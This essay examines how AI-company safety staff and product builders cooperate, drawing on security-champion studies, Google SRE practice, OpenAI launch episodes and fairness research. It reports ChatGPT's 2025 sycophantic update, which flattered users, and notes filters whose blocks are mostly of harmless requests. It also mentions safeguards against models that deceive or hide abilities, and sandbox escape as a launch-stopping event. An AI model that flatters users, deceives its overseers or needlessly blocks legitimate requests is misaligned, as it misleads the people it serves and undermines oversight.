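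Companies first have to choose between asking for volunteers and appointing people. Nguyen-Duc, Cruzes and colleagues surveyed 73 security champions at Visma, a large Norwegian software company, and interviewed 11 people (*Facilitating Security Champions in Software Projects*, 2023). Volunteers and appointees differed notably in their motivation and in how they described their tasks. Volunteers are likely to be more motivated, but the teams that need them may not have any. The UKHSA, Britain's health security agency, requires at least one champion in every delivery team and says that champions should have a strong interest in secure development. A team in which nobody has that interest can't satisfy both rules, and in an AI company this could easily be the team most excited about its feature.

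Appointing security champions is not enough. *Security Champions Without Support* (Gutfleisch, Schöps et al., 2023) followed five development teams at a large e-commerce company after it appointed champions. Adoption of secure practices varied widely between the teams, as did the champions' knowledge and commitment, but the champions agreed that they got too little support from managers and the company's security experts. OWASP, a community that publishes free guidance on software security, describes a more complete failure in *Four Approaches to Security Champions Programs*. A company named champions to show progress to stakeholders and gave them checklists, but no training or time.

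If a builder on the email team spent one day a week as safety champion, they would have 1.5 usable days in a two-week sprint, a tenth of the 15 person-days the team planned for safety tasks. They could ask about batch approval at the standup and perhaps write one test, but they could not replace the safety engineer. The product manager would also have to plan for 1.5 fewer days of feature work.

Central security staff can also use up the champion's time. At the betting company Sportsbet, according to iTnews, people asked champions directly for work outside their role, and the company had to explain that champions were not the security team's "minions". A small safety department at an AI company would be tempted to do the same, since a champion in every team looks like free labour.

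Champions who start out keen can also lose interest. Opdenbusch (2025), in *Enabling Security Champions*, describes a company whose champions met every two weeks, mostly to listen to a speaker, and asked few questions. After a retrospective, the company split them into small groups that each worked independently on their own project, and the full meeting became a progress check every four weeks. Opdenbusch recommends the change but gives no figures on whether the champions stayed longer or found more faults. People who like building things would plausibly prefer a project to a lecture.

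Training can also give engineers wrong or outdated advice. *Caring Not Scaring* (Menges, Hielscher and colleagues, 2023) studied a workshop that trained apprentices as security champions. The workshop influenced their behavior, but the outside experts taught some outdated or incorrect material and recommended practices that contradicted the company's policies. Advice on AI safety goes out of date faster, so a champion who learned last year how to protect a model from prompt injection may now be confidently wrong. Some practitioners in *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (2022) stressed that champions should know the limits of their knowledge and when to ask the security team.

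A champion stays on the product team, so the arrangement is tested when they change jobs or give up the role. A company that relied on one enthusiast is then left with only a vacancy. If the champion has turned their questions into tests and acceptance criteria, the next person can start from those.

### Google's reliability engineers on loan

Google may lend a site reliability engineer (SRE) from elsewhere to an overloaded SRE team, under an arrangement designed for that engineer to leave again. SREs are software engineers who keep Google's services running. They are supposed to divide their time evenly between long-term projects and operational work, such as dealing with alerts and requests. A team may receive the extra engineer when it has so many requests that it can no longer improve anything. This resembles sending an experienced safety engineer to a struggling safety team more than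 moving a product engineer into safety, because the engineer and the team already specialize in reliability.

Google's *Embedding an SRE to Recover from Operational Overload* describes how to place a site reliability engineer (SRE) in an overloaded team. The engineer first watches the team's daily routine and looks for the largest sources of stress and for potential emergencies. They then help write a blameless account of the next outage, because criticising the team's old accounts might make it defensive. Google advises against sending a second engineer, who might also make the team defensive and would not necessarily improve the results.

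The visitor must also avoid fixing things personally, because the team would conclude that "making changes is for other people". Instead, the visitor finds a useful task that one team member can do, explains which problem it would solve permanently, and reviews the result. After two or three rounds, the visitor writes up any further problems for the team to consult. The visitor explains every decision, even when nobody asks, so that the team can eventually predict what the visitor would say about a new design.

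A safety engineer on loan to the email team could work the same way. They would choose one injection attack, show a builder how it gets through, and review the test the builder writes. This would be slower than writing all the tests alone, and a bad idea if the agent were already leaking customers' passwords. But builders who have written three such tests can probably write the fourth after the safety engineer has left.

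Google's visitor finishes by writing a report with tasks that let the team practise what it has learned, then stays available for reviews and checks on progress for a few months. A company could combine Anthropic's exit criteria with this follow-up. It would use the criteria to decide whether a team had finished its repairs, then check three months later whether the team had gone back to its old habits.

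There is little evidence on how often such loans succeed. Google's *Identifying and Recovering from Overload* describes an overloaded team in Zürich that recovered after experienced SREs joined it without preconceptions about the team. Suitable people were hard to find, but the team thought they were well worth the effort. The team also got a new manager, silenced many of its alerts and handed one service back to the developers, so it is impossible to tell how much the newcomers contributed.

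For product engineers, the closer parallel is Google's Mission Control programme, in which they spend six months as SREs. Newson (2016), in *Adventures in SRE-land*, explains that Google wanted more of its engineers to understand what it takes to run a reliable service. About half of the participants choose to remain SREs afterwards. A similar rate would help a safety department recruit, but a product manager who lends it two engineers should expect to get only one back. Engineers who return can bring safety habits into their product teams, so a company that wants those habits to spread should count them as well as those who stay.

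## When safety work and the release date conflict

A builder who spends six months on safety work returns to a team with a release date, which the company probably chose before anyone had tested the product. Good habits help, but the team still has to decide what to do if the launch is on Thursday and the tests are unfinished.

### Why testing runs out of time

Product teams have good reasons to choose a release date early. Customers need notice, marketing staff have an event to organise, and a rival may be about to announce something similar. But a safety engineer can only estimate how long the tests will take to run, not what they will find. If a test goes badly, fixing the problem might take an hour's work on a filter or several weeks of post-training.

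Most tests come last because the testers need a nearly finished model. Suppose a team plans to finish a model four weeks before launch and to spend three of those weeks testing it. If the builders finish three weeks late and the launch date doesn't move, the testers have only one week, even though nobody decided that one week was enough.

The cost of a delay is easier to see than the damage it prevents. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an extra week of testing costs $2 million in lost sales, and that one launch in fifty has a fault that the week would catch and that would otherwise do $200 million of damage. The extra week is worth it because it prevents $4 million of damage on average. But a company that skipped it on 34 launches would have saved $68 million in sales and would have about an even chance of having avoided the damage every time. If it had, its managers could easily conclude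 that the safety engineers had been wrong 34 times. If the extra week does catch a fault, the builders repair it, and nobody can prove that the damage would have happened.

### The GPT-4o tests of 2024

In spring 2024, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4o, its first big chance to apply its new framework for catastrophic risks. Its leaders had set a launch date in May, and the company invited staff to a launch party before testing began. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post, in an article republished by the Sun Journal, that some safety staff felt pressured to hurry. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. The testers compressed the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees.

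A representative of the Preparedness team said a week was enough to complete the tests, though the timing had been "squeezed". The team had expected the time pressure, rehearsed for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company "didn't cut corners", had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future.

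These accounts are compatible, since a week can be long enough to run every test on a list but too short to investigate an odd result. The fallback plan was a good idea because it would have let OpenAI respond to an alarming result by giving up some quality instead of the whole launch. But it relied on somebody having time to understand the results, and the team had already warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time. The party matters less because a company can cancel one, although the invitations can't have made it easier to say no to the launch.

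OpenAI's Preparedness team worked much as central reviewers normally do, and its problem was that it received the finished GPT-4o late. Even the employees who complained expected the model to pass, so there is little reason to think a longer test would have found a catastrophic risk. OpenAI has since rewritten the framework and changed the team's leadership, so the episode is a poor guide to how the company tests models now.

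Jan Leike resigned days after GPT-4o's launch, but his remark about shiny products seems to have been about more than that week. He ran a research team, not the launch tests, and Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, quote him as having disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for "quite some time". William Saunders, a research engineer, complained more specifically of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet a shipping date. He had left in February 2024, so the pressure he described predated the launch.

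### From months to days in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper's sources, eight people familiar with the matter, also described fewer resources and less thorough tests, as *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) recounts. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* compares six months of testing for GPT-4 in 2023 with sometimes less than a week for newer models. The next model, o3, was rumoured to be a week away. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* quotes a tester who blamed demand for the hurry and called it "a recipe for disaster".

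The automated evaluations that OpenAI described the same month are a reasonable but partial defence. A test that once took several people two weeks might now run overnight, and a small improvement to a model may not need six months of study.

But some of the work can't go much faster. A biologist still needs time to judge whether a model's answers would really help someone make a weapon. Some OpenAI researchers reportedly said the company no longer tested rigorously for that risk, which is a more serious complaint than the number of days. The cut in resources also suggests that automation wasn't the whole explanation. All four articles rely on the same Financial Times report, so they don't independently confirm it. None establishes whether the testers were in a central team or embedded with builders.

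### The sycophantic update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. When one user jokingly asked about opening a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, then published an unusually frank review of its mistakes, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025).

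Engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users to see how they react. Users preferred a version that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI also relies on what it calls a "vibe check", in which experienced model designers talk to the model and judge its behavior. The Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, said HH felt off. One member thought it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language.

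OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for its models already discouraged it and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The company had to choose between favourable numbers and the unease of some of its experts, and in its review it admitted that going with the numbers was "the wrong call".

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if people wrote things in Slack that never reached the formal review. OpenAI needed better tests if the testers had only a vague feeling, but if they had named the problem, it needed a rule that made somebody act on it.

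The objectors helped design the product's personality, so they were close to the builders, and arguably builders themselves, rather than a central safety team. It is unknown whether they took part in the product team's sprint planning, but this is still the closest of these cases to embedding. Their closeness to the product gave them an accurate impression of HH before the launch, but not enough influence to stop it.

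This is also the case where a deadline mattered least, since neither account mentions a fixed date. Running the same A/B test for another week would probably have shown again that users were happy. The share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, and HH did well on it.

Part of the cause was that OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them in one model. The update included changes to memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a hypothetical case, five changes that each cut the main signal's influence by a tenth would leave only 59% of it. A safety engineer working with the team behind any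 one change could have approved it in good faith. Somebody therefore has to test the combined model, even if every team has its own safety engineer.

OpenAI staff gave different explanations for the failure. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, who blamed a system message (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation). Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users. Jang's explanation fits the later events better. OpenAI changed the system message on Sunday night, which reduced much of the damage, but still decided to restore the previous model on Monday.

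The previous model, GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI rolled back to GG and no further because it did not want to lose that model's gains in maths, science and coding. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases. A crisis during a conversation also doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it. Even so, the rollback probably ended the company's embarrassment while leaving users at some risk.

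### Robinson's resignation in October 2026

David Robinson's essay on leaving OpenAI, which The Atlantic published on 3 October 2026, criticises the company's whole rhythm of work. Robinson spent three and a half years there, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks necessary, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*.

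He mainly criticizes "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. According to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*, he argues that this approach allows periodic failures, which could become more serious as models become more capable. He would like the labs to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with "careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI safety leader quits, warning AI company's culture is broken*).

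OpenAI replied that it doesn't let models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, Mint reports. OpenAI had just paused some training and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Those decisions show that it sometimes slows down, but they are a weaker answer to Robinson, because a company can stop when a model alarms it and still hurry the ordinary launches in between.

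Robinson worked in Safety Systems, a central department, mainly on the reports that accompany launches. He was well placed to see whether the last weeks before a launch were rushed, but he may have seen less of the problems that engineers on product teams had fixed two months earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he felt he should have stayed and fought for a different approach, but found it next to impossible because everything moved so fast. This seems plausible, since people who go straight from one launch to the next have little time to change how launches work.

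### The builders' case

Builders have reason to be frustrated as well. A builder who gets "It feels off" as a bug report doesn't know whether to change the reward signals, rewrite the system message or do nothing, and can't show that a repair has worked. Late requests are just as annoying. If a safety engineer asks for a new test three days before launch because they have only just thought of it, the builders have to deal with the engineer's poor planning.

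Safety filters also raise far more false alarms than their accuracy suggests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful requests but also blocks 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it will block 95 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the blocked requests are harmless. Some will come from people asking about medicines or computer security because they want to stay safe, so a builder who wants to loosen this filter isn't necessarily careless.

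Even a successful safety improvement can drive people away. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, flattered users less and responded better to signs of mental illness. Some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. These complaints matter because users who leave for a less careful company's chatbot are no safer, but it would be a mistake to give the complaints too much weight, since some of the people who missed the flattery may have been those it was harming.

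The same example shows that delay is not always the cautious choice. If OpenAI had held GPT-5 back for another month of tests, hundreds of millions of people would have spent that month using GPT-4o, which was more sycophantic. A safety engineer who asks for more time should consider what people will use in the meantime.

The builders' best argument is that a limited release reveals things no internal test can. ChatGPT's users noticed its flattery almost at once, though OpenAI's own tests had mostly looked good. OpenAI concluded that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models before launch and give direct feedback.

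However, the A/B test of HH was itself a limited release, and it misled the company because it recorded what people liked. OpenAI's spokesperson defended counting returning users by saying that people come back to something useful. But a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT had found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, since unhappy people may use ChatGPT more, but it does show why a company can't tell from the return rate alone whether it has helped somebody or made them dependent. Limited release works well for finding harms that the company knows how to look for and can undo.

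### Tests that block a launch

A launch-blocking test is one a company chooses in advance. If a release fails it, the release stops until the team fixes the fault or a named person grants an exception. OpenAI had such tests in April 2025, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It used its tests for deception and hallucination (confidently making things up) more to track progress. After the rollback, it promised to treat these and other behavioural problems, including personality, as reasons to block a launch, even on the basis of testers' impressions and even when the A/B results looked good.

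This is a big promise, but it needs a threshold, because some tester will dislike almost any model. For example, a company might agree that if two out of five testers object, the launch waits up to three days while somebody turns the objection into a test. For HH, staff could have written 200 messages in which a user proposes a poor idea, and counted how often each version praised it. If the old version had praised 30 and the new one 70, the testers would clearly have been right. If the figures had been 30 and 33, the builders could have shipped with fewer misgivings. A test like this would also address the builders' complaint about vague requirements.

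People can still disagree about what a written rule means. When GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk, in February 2026, some safety experts claimed that the company had failed to apply safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI disputed that the framework required them in that case. The safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives people or hides its abilities while it is in large-scale use inside the company. Some experts raised doubts about the same kind of safeguard again in July, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). A company can reduce such disputes by applying a draft rule to its last few launches. If two people reach different answers about an old launch, they should rewrite the rule before the next one.

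### Leaving time for repairs

A blocking test is of little use if the company has no time to respond to it. In the earlier example with only a final review, a feature was equally likely to be ready for release after 5 days or after 18. If the company announces a launch for day 5, half the time it will have to either miss the date or ignore a fault. If it announces day 18, it can meet the date as long as the first repair works, but half the time the finished feature will wait 13 days for release.

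Builders will hate the second option. It would be better to wait until day 5 before announcing any date, because the company would then know whether it had a fault to repair and would lose only the publicity from an earlier announcement. If it must announce earlier, it should have a fallback it would be content to ship, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o.

### Error budgets

Google's site reliability engineers have a similar conflict with builders, because new releases are a common cause of outages. They manage it with an error budget, an agreed amount of failure allowed for a service in a given period. If the target is for a service to work 99.9% of the time, it may fail for 0.1% of the time, or 43.2 minutes in 30 days.

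While some of the budget remains, builders may release what they like. Suppose a bad release takes the service down for 30 minutes, leaving 13.2 minutes in the budget. If another outage lasts 20 minutes, the team has overspent by 6.8 minutes, so it stops releasing features and works on reliability until the service is back within its target. Nobody has to argue about whether a particular release is too risky. Under the same agreement, reliability engineers can't demand perfection while the team is within its budget.

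An AI company could use such budgets for frequent, minor failures. The email team might allow the agent to misfile 5 messages in 1,000, and stop adding features if the agent misfiles more. It would make sense to give the safety filters a budget too. If they wrongly block more than, say, 2 harmless requests in 1,000, the safety engineers would have to improve them before adding new ones. Builders might accept a stricter budget for their own mistakes if the safety engineers had one for false alarms.

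### Harms too rare to budget

This approach works poorly for rare and severe harms, partly because a team can't measure them well enough. If a test has no failures in n attempts, the team can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. The team therefore needs about 300 attempts without a failure to show that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, and about 3 million to show that fewer than one in a million do. This assumes the test attempts resemble the real ones, which is doubtful when attackers are looking for whatever the testers missed. Once one attacker finds a working method, thousands of people may copy it the same day.

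A low failure rate can also affect a lot of people. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in 2025, so a failure rate of 0.1%, which would be excellent for many online services, would affect 800,000 of them. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had not necessarily caused their symptoms, but even if it had, a company with a 99.9% target would still have met it.

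Applying an error budget to these harms is also morally problematic. After an outage, the service can be restored and the team's budget resets, but deaths are irreversible, and nobody can recall instructions for a biological weapon once they have spread. Reliability engineers are happy to let builders use any remaining budget on riskier releases, but it would be grotesque to tell a team that it still had one death left this quarter. The budget also reveals a problem only after harm has occurred, which is too late if the first failure is catastrophic.

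For these harms, a company can set limits on events that appear before anyone gets hurt. A single case of an agent escaping its sandbox during a test, or of a model giving a tester useful help with a weapon, could be enough to stop the launch until somebody understands it. Builders will only tolerate a limit of zero if false alarms are rare, so the safety engineers would need to define the event narrowly and check each alarm quickly.

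## How safety staff and builders work together day to day

A team may argue about blocking a launch only a few times a year. In an ordinary sprint, the safety engineer has smaller problems, such as persuading a builder to spend an afternoon on a test. Rohin Shah leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. According to the summary of his December 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, he thinks getting safety work done within a frontier company's competing constraints is harder than knowing what work to do. People with similar jobs at many other technology companies have told researchers much the same.

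The best evidence comes from five interview and survey studies published between 2020 and 2023. They mostly concern fairness (such as whether a model works as well for women as for men) and "responsible AI", the industry's broad term for work on the social effects of its systems. Nearly all participants cared enough about the subject to discuss it with a researcher, so the studies are better evidence of how friction arises than of how common it is.

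### Who has to prove the risk

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom did or had done responsible-AI work at technology companies. The researchers call these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had no authority to require changes and had to build support for each one. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so the sample may well miss some of the worst cases.

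One interviewee, James, was an intern at a large company that depended on keeping users engaged. His team thought the platform should sometimes slow things down to prevent harm, but the team had to show that the company would lose more money by doing nothing. While he was there, he never saw evidence strong enough to show this. Without it, the company's default was to keep building whatever increased engagement.

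This burden is heavier than it looks, because a test can need far more users to detect a rare harm than to detect a small change in common behaviour. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a feature raises the share of users who return each week from 50% to 51%, and also doubles the rate of some serious harm from 1 user in 10,000 to 2. At the usual 5% significance level, an A/B test needs about 39,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise in returning users, and about 235,000 for the same chance of detecting the rise in harm. A test with 40,000 users per group will probably confirm the benefit. It will also find about 4 cases of harm in the group without the feature and 8 in the group with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The safety engineer then has only a suspicion to set against the product manager's result. This example also assumes that the company can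 recognise every case, but people who follow a chatbot's bad advice may never report it.

Builders make unproven claims too. Some product teams assumed that any fairness fix would make their models less accurate. Dave, who worked in Trust and Safety, often encountered this worry but did not find that his suggestions reduced accuracy.

Splitting the burden of proof seems fairer. The safety engineer should have to show that a risk is plausible, or builders would spend their sprints refuting far-fetched ones. After that, whoever can test the risk most easily should do so. On the email team, the builder who wanted batch approval already had early users and could have checked whether they noticed one bad reply in a batch of six.

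### How much evidence is enough

One of Ali's interviewees recommended fairness tools to engineers, who asked him what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. The question was reasonable, but often there was no clear answer.

Some specialists give engineers a number. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) reports on 17 interviews and five workshops with a total of 23 people from 17 companies. One product manager scored models from 1 to 10 and gave a low score to any feature that came without a fairness analysis. The manager said this worked because engineers "just don't like low scores". Another participant always showed engineers something quantitative but didn't think numbers were necessarily the best way to represent fairness.

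Teams may work towards the score and forget the harm. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) reports this concern from several of the 48 practitioners, from 12 technology companies, who helped design a fairness checklist. In the final version, each team defines its own criteria rather than working to set thresholds. The checklist is meant to start discussions that might not otherwise take place.

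A safety engineer probably needs both numerical criteria and discussion. "No more than 2 of these 500 injection attacks may succeed" is a good criterion. But a similar number for whether an agent respects the people who write to its user would be mostly made up, so it is more honest to discuss the agent's behavior.

The team should choose its method early. Gabriel, an ethics specialist in Ali's study, thought major suggestions mainly annoyed product teams when they arrived late, and that early engagement would remove most of the anger. The product manager with the 1-to-10 scores also turned some regular progress meetings into joint evaluations, in which the whole team reviewed the model's possible failures and its false positive and false negative rates. For every step in building the model, the product side supplied a fairness requirement and the engineers supplied a guideline for implementing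 it. A designer who ran similar sessions elsewhere said that people began to collaborate once they "finally understood each other's goals". These are the organisers' own accounts, and their colleagues may have been less enthusiastic.

Builders also have to accept that an earlier answer may no longer hold when the model or its users change. When the designer scheduled another workshop on fairness, a data scientist asked whether they hadn't already done that.

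### Work that depends on favours

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations, mostly in the United States, in late 2019. Fourteen of them worked on responsible AI alone, and eleven did it as volunteers, outside their official jobs. In Madaio's study, the people who spotted fairness problems often happened to sit near each other or meet in the hallway.

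The ethics workers in Ali's study mostly described product teams as agreeable, and one recalled people saying they were happy to help. But another heard, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." They had no formal right to anyone's time, so they relied on diplomacy. Ayesha, a doctoral student who had worked at several technology companies, had to message engineers often enough to make progress but not so often that she became a nuisance. Before presenting results, Dave would find out who had the most influence on a team and make sure that person attended.

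This takes a lot of time and distributes help badly. The specialists worked closely with teams that cared and sometimes gave up on teams that were indifferent or frustrated. A team that has never thought about misuse would get less help than one that keeps asking for advice, even though it probably needs a safety engineer more. This is a good argument for embedding safety engineers in teams, as long as the company assigns them according to risk and doesn't wait for teams to invite them.

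Reorganisations also hurt people who rely on favours. James had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects earlier staff had tried. A safety engineer may spend a year learning which builder will answer a question on a Friday afternoon, but that knowledge is of little use after the company moves the builder to another team.

### What performance reviews leave out

Many of the volunteers in Rakova's study had trouble fitting their responsible-AI work into their performance evaluations, as one interviewee explained. Two years later, Deng and colleagues also found that most of their participants' organisations left fairness out of annual reviews. A machine-learning engineer at a small start-up wrote a crash course in her spare time because colleagues kept asking her the same questions. The company made it standard reading for new employees, but the participants said leaders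 usually overlooked this kind of effort.

The effect on builders may be worse. According to Ali and colleagues, companies were likely to judge people by their contribution to the main product metrics, so a builder who stopped to investigate an ethical concern risked a promotion. Suppose one builder on the email team spends four days on the confirmation step while another builds a feature customers asked for. If their manager counts only features, the first builder will learn to help less next time.

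Safety work is hard to reward well. A bonus for each fault found would encourage people to report trivial ones, while a reward for having no incidents would sometimes go to people who were lucky or hadn't looked for problems. Rakova's interviewees complained that incentives favoured complicated technical solutions, so an engineer who fixed a problem with a simple filter might get less credit than one who spent six months on something elaborate.

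A manager could instead judge particular pieces of work, such as a test that other teams still run a year later, and ask both builders and safety staff how useful the work was. The builders' goals should include the safety tasks they agreed to in planning. None of the five studies tested a change to performance reviews, so these suggestions are a reasonable guess based on people's complaints.

### One specialist and many teams

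Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about responsible AI. Six replied, and only one had heard of a team working on it at their company. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some product managers don't know about the specialists who are supposed to help them.

Siva, a director at a large technology company, gave the researchers a rare view from the builders' side. He said he had never needed to consult the fairness team, because a small team can't keep auditing every product and each product team has its own standards and launch reviews. He also said that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. His confidence is not very reassuring, since academics have repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms, but he is right that a small team can't keep auditing every product.

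If a team's daily standups take 2.5 hours in a two-week sprint and its other regular meetings take 6.5, a safety engineer who works 80 hours in that time and joins one team's meetings has 71 hours left. An engineer embedded in six teams would spend most of the sprint, 54 hours, in meetings. The remaining 26 hours would allow a little over four hours for each team's safety work, while the email team alone needed five days for its injection tests.

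One data scientist in Deng's study found an easier way to reach every team. The company had rejected a fairness checklist several times, but it already required product teams to answer ten privacy questions before any launch. The data scientist made allies on the privacy team and added some fairness questions to the form. Nobody had to persuade the builders to fill it in, and people from other teams started asking how they could help. Still, the form may come too late to change much, and the data scientist doubted the arrangement would last without more support from leaders.

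A full schedule also leaves little time for work that isn't urgent. Parker Barnes says on Google's podcast that there aren't enough hours in the day to solve both today's problems and the ones his team can see coming in six months. He adds that Google is lucky to have research teams whose job is to think ahead. Shah's team usually looks between three months and five years ahead, according to remarks quoted in *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*. Even three months is about six sprints, so a safety engineer whose tasks all come from the current sprint will seldom get to this work.

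### When objecting makes someone unwelcome

A participant in Madaio's study said that no stage of development called for anyone to raise concerns, so the only way to do so was to be an "annoying squeaky wheel". Another had watched senior staff tell a room of junior designers to do the ethical thing and not worry about their careers, which is hard advice to follow. The penalty for raising concerns can be as mild as no longer being invited to planning, but a safety engineer who is left out will learn about new features as late as a central reviewer would.

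Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) collected harsher examples in *It's about power*. They surveyed 115 people in the software industry between May and August 2022 about ethical concerns of any kind, and interviewed 21 of them. One was a consultant whose client wanted software to round off the coordinates of properties when deciding who could buy insurance. He saw that this would wrongly exclude some homes and proposed adding a third answer, "check further", for homes near a boundary. The client said she didn't care, and his manager threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work.

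Objections sometimes succeed. An engineer on hospital software refused to rush out an update that he thought would endanger patients, and the managers reconsidered whether they needed it. Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had concerns, so they make no claim about how often objections succeed or fail. A 2024 survey of 421 developers gives a better idea of how widespread the unease is. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), and most engineers admitted that they would knowingly ignore the problem when put in a compromising position.

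In Widder's study, concerns about bugs were the easiest to resolve, because the company usually wanted the software to work. An engineer who found an error in a safety simulation for construction cranes got an enthusiastic response and a big investigation. Concerns about an intended feature were harder to resolve, and concerns about a whole product or the company's business were the hardest. An embedded safety engineer can therefore expect colleagues to take a leaking confirmation screen seriously but show much less interest in whether an agent should send email at all.

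Some of the people Widder and colleagues interviewed found it harder to object because their boss was friendly or had tried to bond with them. One said that remote work had made objecting easier, since he cared less about his manager's opinion. Others found that trust made it safer to speak, including the insurance consultant, who got on well with a later client. Embedding could plausibly have either effect, so if a safety engineer likes everyone on the team and rarely disagrees with them, the friendships may be part of the reason.

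Ali's interviewees thought people from marginalised groups were more likely to feel they had to speak up and more likely to suffer for it. In Deng's study, the engineer who wrote the crash course felt uncomfortable, as a woman of colour, lecturing colleagues on why fairness mattered. If such people leave or go quiet, the company may lose those most likely to notice certain harms.

### What persuades builders

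Kate, another of Ali's interviewees, learns each team's jargon and very rarely says "fairness" or "ethics". She tells product teams that she is there to help them make a better product. This is sensible when a safety problem is also a quality problem, as when an agent leaks passwords. It is less useful when the safer product is slower or less popular, and a specialist who has only talked about quality may then find it hard to explain why the team should accept those drawbacks.

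Safety engineers probably persuade builders more by doing some of the work than by how they phrase things. Ferreira has no research background, but he now does research because he has to deploy the results. A builder is more likely to trust a safety engineer who will also have to deal with the consequences of a fix.

Simple tools help too. Neel Nanda, who runs a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of models, told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that he had become "a big convert to probes". A probe is a small classifier that checks the calculations a model is already doing for signs of, for example, a harmful request. Nanda called it a really boring technique that actually works. Builders also have reason to like probes, which add little computation and can be adjusted without retraining the model. But Nanda, Shah, Barnes and Ferreira all work on safety, and a product manager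 at the same company might describe these tools differently.

Checklists work only if they suit the team's routine. In aviation, pilots skipped or combined items that seemed redundant and so missed critical actions. Madaio and colleagues drew on this lesson when they arranged their checklist by stage of development and looked for moments when teams already paused. General-purpose checklists can also be too vague to use, so in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues study how practitioners adapt one to their own work. A product manager in Deng's study adapted their company's fairness guidelines by adding examples of what each guideline meant for a product that detects the sentiment of a text.

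Barnes points out that when several people each write part of a model's instructions, they may unintentionally ask it to do opposite things. If the safety engineer and the builders can all read the full text the model receives, they can find the contradiction together instead of arguing from the part each has seen.

Even a good request can fail if nobody has time for it. One of Widder's interviewees had to build an app that tracked employees through their personal phones. He suggested turning the tracking off whenever employees left the work site. His manager agreed that the company couldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but refused to approve the change because it was too much work.

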